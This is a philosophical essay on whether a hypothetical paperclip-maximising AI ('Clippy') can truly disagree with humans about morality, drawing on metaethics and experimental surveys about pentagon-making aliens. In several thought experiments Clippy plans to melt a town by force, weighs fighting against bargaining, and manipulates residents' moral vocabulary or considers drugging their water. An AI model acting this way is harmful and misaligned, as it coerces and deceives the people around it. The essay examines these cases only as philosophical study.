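Another possible sign is how people think they should settle the matter. Manne and Sobel (2014), discussing an argument by the philosopher David Enoch, contrast two kinds of case. Suppose two friends have a free afternoon and want to share it, but one prefers tennis and the other a film. They should usually compromise or flip a coin. But if they disagree about a matter of fact, such as which road leads to the cinema, a coin seems like the wrong way to decide. The residents' refusal to flip a coin with Clippy over the school doesn't show that they have more than a clash of preferences, because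 they would also refuse to flip one with a hungry bear. They would refuse in either case because the children's lives are not theirs to gamble with.

Clippy has no such scruple. If it had a 90 per cent chance of melting the town by force, it would refuse the coin toss. If the residents armed themselves and cut that chance to 30 per cent, it would accept, because it would expect three billion paperclips from fighting and five billion from the toss. Its view of the residents' argument would be the same either way.

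Conflicts and disagreements also end differently. Someone on LessWrong wondered whether a paperclip made of lead could be called a pencil. If it could, a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser could pool their factories and have nothing left to fight about. If the residents give Clippy a mountain of iron ore in exchange for sparing the town, that conflict ends too, but they still think that melting the town would have been wrong. After a similar truce between two humans, each may still think the other was wrong, whereas here only the residents hold such an opinion.

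Bex-Priestley and Shemmer find Stevenson's and Gibbard's accounts problematic. They propose instead that two people disagree if and only if they have different attitudes and, given a project they share, the difference implies that at least one of them has reason to change. The diners share the project of eating together, which they can't do if one goes out for noodles and the other for pizza. If they give up the project and eat separately, they no longer disagree. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, add that the project's standards determine who has reason to change, and conclude that people can disagree without conflicting beliefs.

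This condition gives the right result for Milan, since the two kings had no joint project for their rivalry to spoil. It also seems right about Clippy. If Clippy and the town council ran a scrapyard together, they could disagree about its opening hours. But they share no project that would give Clippy a reason to stop wanting the town's steel or the residents a reason to offer it, so they have a conflict over melting the steel, not a disagreement.

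The theory has more trouble explaining disagreement between strangers. A resident seems to disagree about slavery with a Roman slaveholder who died two thousand years ago, but it isn't obvious what project they share. One could reply that everyone who wonders how people should live shares the project of working it out. The resident and the Roman would then disagree, but Clippy still wouldn't disagree with either of them, because it is interested in how people should live only as a way to get paperclips.

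### Arguing about what a word should mean

Another view is that people who disagree make claims that can't both be right, but that these claims may lie outside the literal meaning of what they say. Hare inferred that the missionary and the cannibals mean the same thing by "good" from the fact that they really disagree. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, think he was wrong to infer this. The inference assumes that people who really disagree must be making incompatible literal claims.

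Plunkett and Sundell use an example about helium to show that the assumption is false. One person says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom," and another says, "No, there are two." On a common theory of number words, the first speaker has literally said only that there is at least one proton, and the second that there are at least two. Both claims are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first believes and implies that there is exactly one.

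These two speakers mean the same thing by their words, but other pairs do not. Suppose Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking. Oscar says that it is spicy and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all, although they agree about what it tastes like. Nothing has yet settled how hot a dish must be to count as "spicy", so each of them uses the word with a different threshold and says something true. Each is also pressing the other to accept their own threshold, which matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word to argue about how to use it.

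Such disputes can also arise over words with no adjustable threshold. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard people on sports radio argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Everybody knew which races the horse had won. If one side consistently applies "athlete" to animals and the other never does, they plausibly have different concepts, and what each side says is true in its own sense of the word. But people admire and reward whatever they call an athlete, so both sides have reason to want others to use their concept.

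The same exchange can be a misunderstanding in one setting and a negotiation in another. If a Briton says that burgers come with chips, and an American who takes "chips" to mean crisps says that they don't, they have only misunderstood each other. But if they work for the same catering company and are arguing over the menu, they may understand each other perfectly and still have to settle what to print.

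The choice between concepts isn't always a matter of taste, either. A chef who denies that a tomato is a fruit may be right in the chef's sense of "fruit", but the botanist's concept is better in a biology lesson because it groups things that belong together in nature.

Plunkett and Sundell's treatment of Moral Twin Earth works like this:

1. An Earthling uses "morally right" for whatever maximises overall happiness, and a twin uses it for whatever accords with Kant's categorical imperative.
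2. The Earthling says that it is often right to lie in order to make people happy. The twin says that it never is. Each speaks truly in his own language.
3. On both planets, whatever people call "morally right" guides how they treat one another and what they hold one another responsible for.
4. By using the phrase in his own way, each speaker recommends his own concept for that job.
5. The two recommendations are incompatible, so the speakers disagree, even though they mean different things.

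The twins disagreed before they met, since each already had a view about which concept to use. Plunkett and Sundell need only show that this account of the twins is possible, and they don't insist that it is correct. If it is possible, nobody can infer from a real disagreement alone that the parties mean the same thing. Nor does an argument about a word show that the parties mean different things by it. In *Non-Epistemic Disagreements*, Landrum describes the Secretariat dispute using pairs of worlds and plans like Gibbard's. On this description, the two sides share all their factual beliefs and one concept of an athlete, but differ over whether to treat the horse as one.

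### Two words for one lake

In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms* (2014), Heimir Geirsson also denies that disagreement requires shared reference, but does so by distinguishing what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. If I mistake Peter for Paul and say "Paul looks tired", I can be talking about Peter, and you can understand me and disagree.

Suppose that Earthlings visit Putnam's Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ, and argue with the locals about how to limit access to groundwater. After they settle the dispute, a chemist tells them that "water" refers to different substances in their two languages. Geirsson thinks it would be absurd to conclude that they had never really disagreed, because they were all talking about the liquid under their feet. On his view, disagreement requires only that both parties *use* their words to refer to the same thing.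 He adds that the two words share much of their meaning, since both stand for a colourless, tasteless liquid, and that this large overlap may be enough for disagreement.

The philosopher Michael Rubin has argued that this reply does not rescue moral realists from Moral Twin Earth. He says the same of Merli's suggestion that the Earthlings and the twins have a practical disagreement about what to do, not a moral one. One problem with Geirsson's comparison is that the visitors can point to a lake and, once they know that it contains XYZ, go on discussing it under any name they like. Two people arguing about whether a lie was right can point to the same lie, but they also need to be talking about the same property. If the Earthling uses "right" for the property that the twins' word refers to, she is asking whether the lie fits the twins' rules. She may well agree that it doesn't, but that isn't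 what she wanted to argue about.

The appeal to overlapping meanings has a similar weakness. "Legal in France" and "legal in Spain" share most of their meaning, but someone who says a drug is legal in France doesn't contradict someone who says it is illegal in Spain. "Ought" and "clippy-should" both apply to actions and both help to settle what somebody does, but this overlap is no better evidence that the resident and the borrower contradict each other. The borrower also doesn't use "should" to refer to what the residents have in mind.

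### Could the paperclip maximiser negotiate?

Suppose Clippy notices that the residents stop blocking roads once they believe an act is right. It might fund a philosophy chair at the local college and argue at public meetings that "right" should cover anything that puts idle metal to use. The residents would argue back, and to an observer this would look much like the dispute about Secretariat.

Clippy could argue with humans over how to use a moral word even though it cares only about paperclips. An advertising agency can fight hard over whether a breakfast cereal counts as "healthy" without caring about anyone's health. Plunkett and Sundell observe that people at a political rally may refuse to restate their point in other words, because the audience's existing feelings about a word are useful to them. Clippy would put a drug in the water instead if that took fewer resources, but until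 then it would be taking part in the argument.

It is harder to find a claim about the word "right" that Clippy accepts and the residents reject. The residents think that people should not use the word as Clippy suggests. Clippy thinks that people *clippy-should* use it that way, meaning that this would lead to the most paperclips, and the residents may agree that it would. The dispute about "right" therefore raises the same puzzle about "should" as before. The sports fans could argue about how to use "athlete" because they meant the same thing by "should".

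Plunkett and Sundell call a normative word basic if we can't explain its meaning in terms of other normative words, and "ought" may be one. People negotiating over how to use such a word would have to ask something like "How should we use 'should'?", which they can't state without using the disputed word. Plunkett and Sundell allow that real disagreements involving basic words may require a shared meaning, but they point out that philosophers haven't settled which words are basic.

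In a footnote, they consider whether such a dispute could be about which concept *to use*, rather than which one we should use. Clippy and the residents have incompatible aims for the word "right". But this replaces a clash of plans about a town with a clash of plans about a word, and we still need to know what makes it a disagreement and not just a conflict. The same goes for the philosopher Stijn van Gorkum's proposal that speakers with different moral concepts can each use their own to convey where they stand, and so disagree in attitude.

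Clippy could negotiate over other words. Suppose it has signed a treaty giving it the town's scrap, and the two sides argue over whether a church bell nobody rings any more is scrap. Both want the treaty to last, and each can offer reasons the other will take seriously. For example, the town could point out that it will stop cooperating if it has to hand over its bells. This is a real metalinguistic negotiation, like the caterers' argument about their menu. But Clippy cares about the treaty only as a means to making paperclips, and will drop the argument when the treaty stops helping it make them.

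The table applies each account to a resident who sincerely judges that Clippy ought not to melt the town. It assumes there is no wire mill and that the borrower and the knower mean what they say.

| Does Clippy disagree with the resident? | Borrower | Knower | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson: opposed attitudes, and a motive to change the other's | Yes, in attitude | Yes, in attitude, though it also calls the melting wrong | Yes, in attitude, without any moral words |
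| Gibbard: incompatible plans | Yes, if its choices count as plans | Yes, because it plans to melt the town, so its "ought not" can't be a judgement about what to do | Yes, if its choices count as plans |
| Bex-Priestley and Shemmer: a shared project gives someone reason to change | No, only a conflict | No, only a conflict | No, only a conflict |
| Plunkett and Sundell: incompatible views about which concept to use | Doubtful, because the disputed word is "should" itself | No, it accepts the resident's concept and her verdict | No, it has no view about which moral concept anyone should use |
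| Geirsson: both use their words to refer to the same thing | No, it uses "should" for its own standard | No, it refers to the same thing but agrees with her about it | No, it makes no moral claim |

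## What do people say when asked about disagreement with alien minds?

Much of the argument so far depends on what seems obvious about imaginary cases. Horgan and Timmons's argument requires it to be obvious that an Earthling and a twin contradict each other, and Chappell thought it obvious that Bob and Sally disagree however deeply they differ. Philosophers tend to check such claims by asking themselves and their colleagues, but some psychologists and philosophers have put similar cases to students and people recruited online. Several of their experiments feature an alien that wants to fill the universe with pentagons.

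### The usual answer, and a doubt about it

In most of these experiments, participants read about two people who give opposite verdicts on an act, then say whether at least one of them must be mistaken. Shaun Nichols (2004) invented John, who thinks it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who thinks it isn't. Most participants sided with one of them rather than answering that there was no fact of the matter. Accounts of how many did so differ. Sarkissian (2016), in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, gives about 57 per cent, and an earlier paper he co-wrote gives about 78. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) told participants that somebody else in the study had contradicted them. On moral questions, 70 per cent replied that the other person was surely mistaken.

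But people's answers depend heavily on the issue. When Goodwin and Darley asked whether various moral statements were true, false or matters of opinion, most participants said it was true that robbery is wrong, but the overwhelming majority called a statement about abortion a matter of opinion. In later work, the two psychologists found that people are more likely to think a moral question has a right answer when they believe most other Americans agree about it.

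Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, had a different doubt about such studies, because both parties came from the same background. If a researcher asks Americans about two people who disagree over whether January is a winter month, the Americans will presumably say that one of them is wrong. They assume that both people live in the northern hemisphere, and would answer differently if one were in Australia. If people also judge moral wrongness relative to an assumed background, researchers will find out only by making one of the parties much stranger.

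### The pentagon makers

In the first of their six studies, 223 philosophy students at Baruch College in New York considered two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. The students were asked to imagine that a classmate thinks each act is morally wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. Depending on the student's group, the other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college; a member of the Mamilons, an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture; or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to "increase the total number of equilateral pentagons in the universe".

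*Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller description of the Pentars. They feel neither pleasure nor pain. They cooperate very efficiently to reshape every object they can find into a perfect pentagon, and they kill one another when that helps and make the dead into pentagons. If they made paperclips instead, they would be very like the linguist's thousands of copies of Clippy.

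The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two parties must be wrong. The average was 5.4 when the other party was Sam, 4.4 when it was a Mamilon and 3.2 when it was a Pentar. So the students generally thought the classmate or Sam was wrong, but leaned towards saying the classmate and the Pentar could both be right.

The remaining studies were mostly designed to rule out less interesting explanations of this result. American students might just think it rude to criticise other cultures, so Sarkissian and colleagues repeated the study with 151 students in Singapore. They found the same pattern, but it was much weaker. The identity of the other party accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 16 per cent in New York. Next, 61 students at the College of Charleston answered about Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar together. People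 who notice a difference in their answers and think it is a bias often remove it, but these students' answers still differed, with averages of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7.

Another 118 Charleston students read that the killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian. The attacker's nationality made no overall difference to their answers, but the identity of the person judging the act still did. The students seem to have applied a different standard to each judge, even when both were judging the same stabbing. This is surprising, because someone who thinks people should be judged by local customs would expect the standard to depend on where Dylan lives.

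The last two studies left out the Pentars and used only the Mamilons. Among 88 students at Duke University, the average was 3.3 when the Mamilon and a classmate differed over a theft from the Red Cross or a broken promise to take a sick child to hospital. It was 5.5 when they differed over whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, or whether pasta grows on trees, so the students weren't relativists about everything. The final study, with 90 Duke students, tested whether people who say that both parties could be right mean only that both have good reasons for their views. On the moral cases, students tended to reject the claim that one of the beliefs must be incorrect (2.9) but were slightly inclined to accept that one party lacked good reason for it (4.4). On Napoleon and pasta, they were inclined to accept that one belief must be incorrect (4.7) but tended to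 reject the claim that one party lacked good reason (3.0). They apparently thought that a Mamilon could hardly be blamed for knowing little about Napoleon, but was still wrong to believe he flew into battle by helicopter.

FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one replication of this work, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, and marks it as successful.

### Disagreeing when nobody need be wrong

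None of these students had to say whether the two parties *disagreed*. Philosophers often treat this as the same question as whether one party must be saying something false, or at least infer that if the Earthling and the twin disagree, one of them must be. Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested this inference by asking the two questions separately.

In the story, Sam (or a Mamilon, or a Pentar) tells a companion that Dylan didn't do anything morally wrong. Jim, an American, overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In the first experiment, 248 people recruited online rated either whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect or whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". In the second, with 521 people, Jim left out the "No", and the question about it was replaced by one about whether he and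 the other speaker disagreed.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Same culture | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "No" is appropriate | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| First experiment: one must be incorrect | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment: they disagree | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Second experiment: one must be incorrect | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

People were nearly as sure that Jim disagrees with a Pentar as that he disagrees with another American, but much less sure that either Jim or the Pentar is wrong. A third experiment, with 299 people, found this gap for Dylan (5.1 for "No" and 3.7 for "incorrect"). It found no significant gap when a Pentar claimed that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter (5.6 and 5.2).

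This is a problem for both sides of the argument about Clippy. Yudkowsky held that two agents disagree only if one of them could be wrong about a shared subject, but people seem willing to say "disagree" without being sure of that. Horgan and Timmons needed people to feel that one party must be wrong, and many people don't feel this about Pentars. The twins are much more like us than Pentars are, so Horgan and Timmons may still be right about the twins. Suarez (2021), in *Theory-Indexed Moral Contextualism*, uses the result against Horgan and Timmons, with the example of aliens whose morality is to accumulate nitrogen. However, each participant answered only one of the two questions, so nobody had the chance to say "they disagree, and neither need be wrong", though the averages suggest that quite a few people would have said it.

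Khoo and Knobe explain how such a disagreement could work by drawing on a common view in linguistics. On this view, an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground, meaning what everybody in the conversation takes for granted. Suppose John is looking for his keys and says, "They might be in the drawer," and Sabrina replies, "No, I have them here." Given what John knew, what he said was arguably true. But he was proposing that they treat the drawer as a possibility and Sabrina was proposing that they rule it out, and they can't do both. In the same way, Jim proposes norms that forbid what Dylan did, and the Pentar proposes norms that allow it. Each may be speaking truly relative to his own norms, but they can't add both sets of norms to the common ground.

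Disagreement in this sense is something people do in conversation. Khoo and Knobe point out that two people who believe the same thing can disagree in this way if one of them denies it out of politeness. So if the knower believes that the town ought not to be melted down but, to keep a resident calm, tells her that melting it would be fine, the two of them disagree. They wouldn't disagree if it melted the town without saying anything. Yudkowsky and his critics weren't arguing about disagreement in this sense, though it may be a perfectly good use of the word.

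### Does the alien know what a stabbing is?

Sousa and colleagues, including Goodwin, who also worked on the earlier surveys, suspected that many people who said the classmate and the Pentar could both be right were imagining two different acts. A creature that has never felt pain might suppose that the passer-by had agreed to the stabbing or deserved it, and a participant might think the creature would be right about a stabbing of that kind.

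They first repeated the earlier design with 615 people online, and got averages of 5.8 for Sam, 4.9 for the Mamilon and 4.3 for the Pentar. They then asked participants what they had been assuming. Participants tended to agree that Sam understood that the victim didn't want to be harmed (5.7), were less sure that the Mamilon did (4.5), and tended to disagree that the Pentar did (3.4). Participants who assumed more understanding were more likely to say that one party must be mistaken. But this explains only part of the result, because the difference between answers about Sam and the Pentar only fell from 1.5 points to 1.1 when the researchers allowed for two of these assumptions. The explanation is also slightly odd, because a Pentar who thinks that the passer-by agreed to be stabbed is plainly mistaken about what Dylan did.

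In their next two studies, the researchers spelled out that the victim was innocent and unwilling, or that the murdered child was healthy. They replaced the scale with three possible answers, renamed the alien Velvet, and stopped mentioning pentagons. Velvet thinks the act isn't wrong, even if Americans think it is. The first three rows of the table come from a study of 244 people. The other rows come from a study of 238 people, which varied what Velvet could feel and whether she understood that humans hate being stabbed because it hurts.

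| Who disagrees with Sam | Only Sam is correct | Both are correct | There is no truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| A Mamilon | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Velvet, who feels no love, friendship, pleasure or pain | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Velvet with human feelings, who understands | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Velvet without those feelings, who understands | 70% | 23% | 7% |
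| Velvet without those feelings, who doesn't understand | 48% | 34% | 18% |

When Velvet understood what a stabbing is like for the victim, most people said that only Sam was correct, whether or not Velvet had feelings of her own. Sousa and colleagues conclude that people had hesitated to call Velvet wrong mainly because of her ignorance, not her strange outlook.

This is persuasive about Velvet, but Clippy fully understands the act and has a goal that no human shares. The Pentars had such a goal, but participants doubted that they understood the act. Velvet understood it, but participants knew nothing about her goals. None of these experiments describes an alien with both features. The table also contains a hint that feelings do make a difference. Among the versions of Velvet who understood the act, taking away her feelings raised the share of people who said "both are correct" from 6 to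 23 per cent. In their comparison, the researchers combined that answer with "no truth of the matter", which became rarer, so the total hardly changed.

The three answer options may also have made it hard to express relativism. Nearly everyone in the last study thought the stabbing was wrong, and people who wanted to condemn it would naturally choose "only Sam is correct". Someone who thinks Velvet's verdict is true by Velvet's standards might still be reluctant to tick a box that calls it correct.

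Participants in two further studies judged whether an outsider was right to say that a Mamilon custom is wrong regardless of what the Mamilons think. When a father suffocated a healthy child because he found it unattractive, 92 per cent said the outsider was right, but only 37 per cent did when the child was dying of a contagious disease. Sousa and colleagues take this to support their hypothesis that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong if they see it as unjust. Most people would presumably see melting down an inhabited town as unjust, so on this hypothesis they would call it wrong whatever Clippy thought.

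The experiments give good evidence that people become less sure that somebody must be wrong as the other party becomes stranger, but much weaker evidence that people think a human and a Pentar can both be right. The average answer about the Pentar was 3.2 in New York, but between 3.7 and 4.3 in the later American samples, close to the midpoint of 4. Many participants in the 2021 replication must still have chosen answers near one end of the scale or the other, because the answers about the Pentar had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.3, and it would have been only 2.0 if equal numbers had chosen each point. So people seem to be divided about Pentars, much as philosophers are about Clippy, rather than mostly undecided.

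### What the answers are evidence of

To explain what they infer from these answers, Khoo and Knobe imagine researchers studying what the English word "here" means. The researchers tell participants that a speaker in one place says, "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second," and a speaker somewhere else says, "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second." They then ask whether one of the speakers must be incorrect. A participant who knows no physics may give the wrong answer. But if she thinks both could be right, she has shown that she understands "here" can refer to different places, and the researchers have learned something about English.

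The experiments on "wrong" are supposed to work in the same way. If "wrong" expresses the same factual claim whoever uses it, then it follows from the word's meaning alone that Jim and the Pentar can't both be right, and competent English speakers should notice this. Many don't, which is some evidence against that account. Khoo and Knobe admit it isn't decisive. A defender of the account could say that participants understood "wrong" but let a half-remembered theory about cultural relativity override their understanding, or that they used "incorrect" to mean something other than "false".

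People's answers may also depend on how they want to look to others. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, suggest that saying "both could be right" is partly a way to signal tolerance, and they found that people saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic. When their participants tried to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, they changed their answers to suit that person. But merely telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is unclear how much this matters in an ordinary survey. It is also hard to see whom participants would fear offending by calling a Pentar mistaken.

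These results don't show whether there are moral facts that apply to Pentars. A philosopher who thinks that all fully rational agents would converge on the same values can accept every number above and say that the participants who thought both parties could be right were mistaken about morality, just as people can be mistaken about the speed of light. The results also don't show whether Jim and the Pentar really disagree, only whether English speakers would say they do. Their sentences look like opposites, which may be enough for people to say "they disagree". To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a comparison with speakers who obviously mean different things by a word, such as the Briton and the American who differ over whether burgers come with chips.

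The stories also give the alien a moral opinion, and whether Clippy has such an opinion is in dispute. Participants read that the Pentar "thinks" the killing is morally permissible, or they see it say in plain English that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, so the linguist's work of translation has already been done. The knower would have said that Dylan did wrong, and the predictor would have had no opinion about it. A more direct test of Yudkowsky's claim would describe only what the Pentars do and know, and let participants decide whether the Pentars have any view about right and wrong.

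## Can an agent know that an act is wrong and not care?

The knower agrees with the residents that it ought not to melt the town, but it lights the furnaces anyway. We have assumed that such an agent is possible, but motivational internalists think the description contradicts itself. If they are right, any Clippy that looks like a knower is really a borrower or a predictor.

### How close is the link?

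Moral judgements usually affect what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and sometimes joins the protest line outside a clinic. If Thomson persuades her that it is permissible, we expect her to stop going. Other beliefs seem to work differently. Someone who learns that an antibiotic cures an infection may feel no urge to take it unless she thinks she has the infection and wants to get rid of it.

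Plato, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him, thought that anyone who knew the good would pursue it, whatever else they wanted. On that view, the residents could save the town just by getting Clippy to understand the good. Contemporary philosophers reject this, because people so often do things they believe are wrong. The simplest modern form of motivational internalism claims much less: nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having at least some motivation to do it. This view allows for a thief who feels slight unease but takes the wallet anyway. Clippy has no unease, because it values only paperclips. If simple internalism is true, a Clippy that knows an act is wrong and doesn't care is conceptually impossible.

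Internalism also matters because it is a premise in an argument that goes back to David Hume:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate anyone nor produce anything else that does.
3. So moral judgements are not beliefs.

Expressivists welcome the conclusion and can easily explain why there couldn't be a knower. On their view, judging the melting wrong is a way of being against it, and Clippy isn't against it. Cognitivists have to reject one of the premises. Some reject the second and say that a moral belief can motivate a person without help from any desire. Others, the motivational externalists, reject the first and say that a moral judgement motivates only people who also have a suitable desire, such as a wish to do what is right. They can accept that a knower is possible, because it would have the moral belief but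 lack the desire.

### The amoralist

The externalists' main example is the amoralist, who makes sincere moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. The American philosopher David Brink argued in 1989 that we can easily conceive of such a person, and that some probably exist. Externalists add that people have long asked "Why be moral?" It is hard to see how anyone could seriously ask this if recognising a duty always came with a motive to fulfil it.

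Hare answered that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. A criminal who wants a shorter sentence tells the judge he knows that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that it is the kind of thing other people call wrong. On this view, when the knower says that melting the town would be wrong, it is reporting what the residents think. It would then be a predictor that had picked up the residents' way of talking.

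Brink complained that this doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough, because an amoralist might have moral opinions that nobody else shares. Suppose Clippy concludes that the foundry is wrong to employ children, although every resident thinks it is fine. Clippy can't mean that the residents call this wrong, because it knows they don't. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, replies that an atheist may think, perhaps correctly, that he interprets Scripture better than believers do. Clippy could likewise mean that the residents' own moral code, properly applied, condemns the foundry. This reply works only if Clippy's verdicts are fairly close to some code that people accept. If they were wildly different from anyone's, and Clippy didn't care about them, Lenman thinks we would have no idea what it was talking about.

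Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher who defended a form of internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994), thinks that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail because they haven't mastered the concepts. He doesn't insist that they are talking about other people's opinions. He compares them to someone blind from birth who is connected to a machine that detects the colours of surfaces, and who calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anybody. Some philosophers think that she can't have the concept of red without ever seeing colours, and others think that her reliable use of the word is enough. Smith argues that this reliability can't settle the question, since both sides already accept it. So even if Clippy sorts acts into right and wrong without error, we would still have to ask whether it has the concept of wrongness.

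The comparison is a fair challenge to externalists, but it doesn't show that the amoralist lacks anything he needs in order to know that an act is wrong. Most of us find out what colour things are by seeing them, but we don't generally find out that an act is wrong by noticing that we have lost the urge to do it. A resident on a housing committee may work out that a plan is unfair to the tenants and only afterwards find out how much he minds.

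Lenman has an example that suits internalism better. Suppose some aliens don't eat, and their scientists study a chemical property out of curiosity. The property belongs to all and only the foods that humans find delicious. The results would excite chefs on Earth, but the aliens haven't discovered that anything is delicious, because they don't have that concept. If "wrong" works like "delicious", Clippy could have a perfect list of wrong acts without thinking what we think when we call them wrong. Externalists would deny that "wrong" works like that, and the example gives them no reason to change their minds.

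Internalists and externalists each think the other side has the burden of proof. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir considers somebody who seems to make a moral judgement and shows no sign of caring. He might be lying, have misunderstood the word, care a little without showing it, or mean what he says and not care. She thinks internalists need an argument for ruling out the last explanation before looking at the case. Lenman thinks externalists need to explain what the amoralist's belief amounts to, and how somebody who believes that an act is wrong and doesn't care at all differs from somebody who doesn't believe it.

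An externalist could answer that the knower draws conclusions from its belief, such as that anyone who helps with the furnaces is also acting wrongly, and that a worker tricked into helping is less to blame. The predictor only forecasts that the residents will draw these conclusions, though this difference may shrink if it can also forecast what they would think after long reflection.

### Moved, or else irrational

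Depression is a problem for simple internalism. A depressed man may think that he ought to visit his mother but feel no inclination to go. Many internalists have therefore added a condition. On Smith's version, anyone who judges that she ought to do something either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational. His reason is that to think an act right is, roughly, to think that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Someone who thinks this and has no desire to do it is failing by her own standards, a bit like someone who accepts that all the evidence points to rain and still doesn't expect any.

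On Smith's view, an agent can know that an act is wrong and not care, but only if it is irrational. To judge in Smith's sense that melting the town is wrong, Clippy would have to believe that a fully rational version of itself would want it to spare the town. Clippy is irrational if it believes this and is still unmoved. Without that belief, it hasn't made the judgement, even if it talks fluently about the residents' rights. Smith's critics doubt that a fully rational Clippy would actually want to spare the town.

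The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that restricting internalism to practically rational people may make it trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what you judge best, then internalism is true by definition, and we learn nothing in particular about morality from it.

Other internalists have proposed different conditions with humans in mind, which makes them awkward to apply to Clippy. Jamie Dreier suggested that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal. Clippy isn't normal by human standards, so it could be an unmoved knower, but it couldn't be one if the standard is what's normal for a paperclip maximiser. John McDowell and others hold that a person who fully perceives what a situation morally requires will want to do it. On that view, Clippy might know that the melting is wrong only in the way that someone without a sense of humour knows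 a joke is funny, because other people laugh.

### Is it a fetish to want to do right?

Smith also has an argument against externalism that doesn't depend on whether we can imagine an amoralist. Suppose a resident has always defended the foundry, but a neighbour persuades her that it is wrong to employ the children, and she begins to campaign against it. Smith says that in a good and strong-willed person the judgement itself brings a new concern for the children. An externalist has to explain her new motivation by a desire she already had. She didn't want to get the children out of the foundry before, so Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do the right thing, whatever it may be.

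Smith finds this an ugly picture of a good person. She would want to help the children only because helping them had turned out to be right, whereas good people care directly about fairness and the welfare of those they love. He calls caring only about doing right as such "a fetish or moral vice".

Svavarsdóttir accepts that good people have something close to the desire that Smith describes, but sees nothing wrong with it. Someone who wants to be moral can also want her neighbours to be happy for its own sake, and she doesn't have to think "this is the right thing to do" whenever she helps someone. The desire to be moral may only lead her from judging that she ought to help to wanting to help, and the new desire can then continue without it. The resident, for example, might join the campaign because she wants to do right, then get to know the children and keep campaigning for their sake.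 David Copp, another critic of Smith, suggests that she may not even need a general desire to be moral. She might just be disposed to start wanting whatever she comes to believe is right.

These replies seem to me hard to dismiss once we remember people who are unsure what to do. A juror may badly want to reach the right verdict before she has any idea what it is, and we don't think worse of her for it.

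 Her wish to do right, whatever that turns out to be, doesn't look like a fetish.

Smith's argument is about good people and doesn't directly concern Clippy, but it shows what each side thinks Clippy lacks. Svavarsdóttir thinks it lacks a desire. On her view, if an engineer got past Clippy's defences and installed that desire, Clippy would put out the furnaces without having learned anything new about the town. An internalist thinks that to move a rational Clippy, the engineer would also have to change what it is able to judge.

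### A planet of moral scientists

Lenman thinks amoralists seem possible only while we imagine them surrounded by people who care about morality, as Clippy has been so far. He describes a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are much better than we are at discovering moral facts but have no interest in acting on them. Their universities have morality departments, where moral scientists record these facts as astronomers record distant stars. Lenman finds the story preposterous, and argues that it shouldn't be if externalism is true.

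Hare's inverted commas would explain why a whole planet of amoralists is preposterous. A person can use "good" to mean "what other people call good" only if some other people use the word in its ordinary sense. Brink could reply that the link between moral judgement and motivation rests on deep facts about human nature, such as sympathy, so a planet of indifferent people is bound to strike us as bizarre. Lenman answers that this would make a single amoralist just as bizarre, and Brink needed the single amoralist to be believable.

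That answer is less effective against a planet of paperclip maximisers, since nobody expects them to have human sympathy. They wouldn't have morality departments either, but only because they would rather spend the money on wire. If humans offered them iron in return for reliable verdicts on difficult moral cases, they would open a department at once, and it would be no more absurd than a wine laboratory with a teetotal staff. But this example involves humans again, and Lenman could say that the maximisers are studying *our* morality. If humans had never existed, it is hard to say what would make one of the maximisers' many ways of classifying actions a classification into right and wrong.

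Some internalists have concluded that the link doesn't have to hold for every judgement. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) compares two people who say that a life of service is good but don't care about anyone else. One of them used to care, and it seems natural to say that she has kept her opinion and lost her motivation. The other has never cared, and it is less clear that she holds the opinion at all. On this view, a judgement that doesn't motivate can still be a moral judgement if it is suitably connected to others that do, such as the same person's earlier judgements. So an AI that once cared about people, but now cares only about paperclips because of some fault, could still know that melting towns is wrong, while a Clippy built from the start to make paperclips could not.

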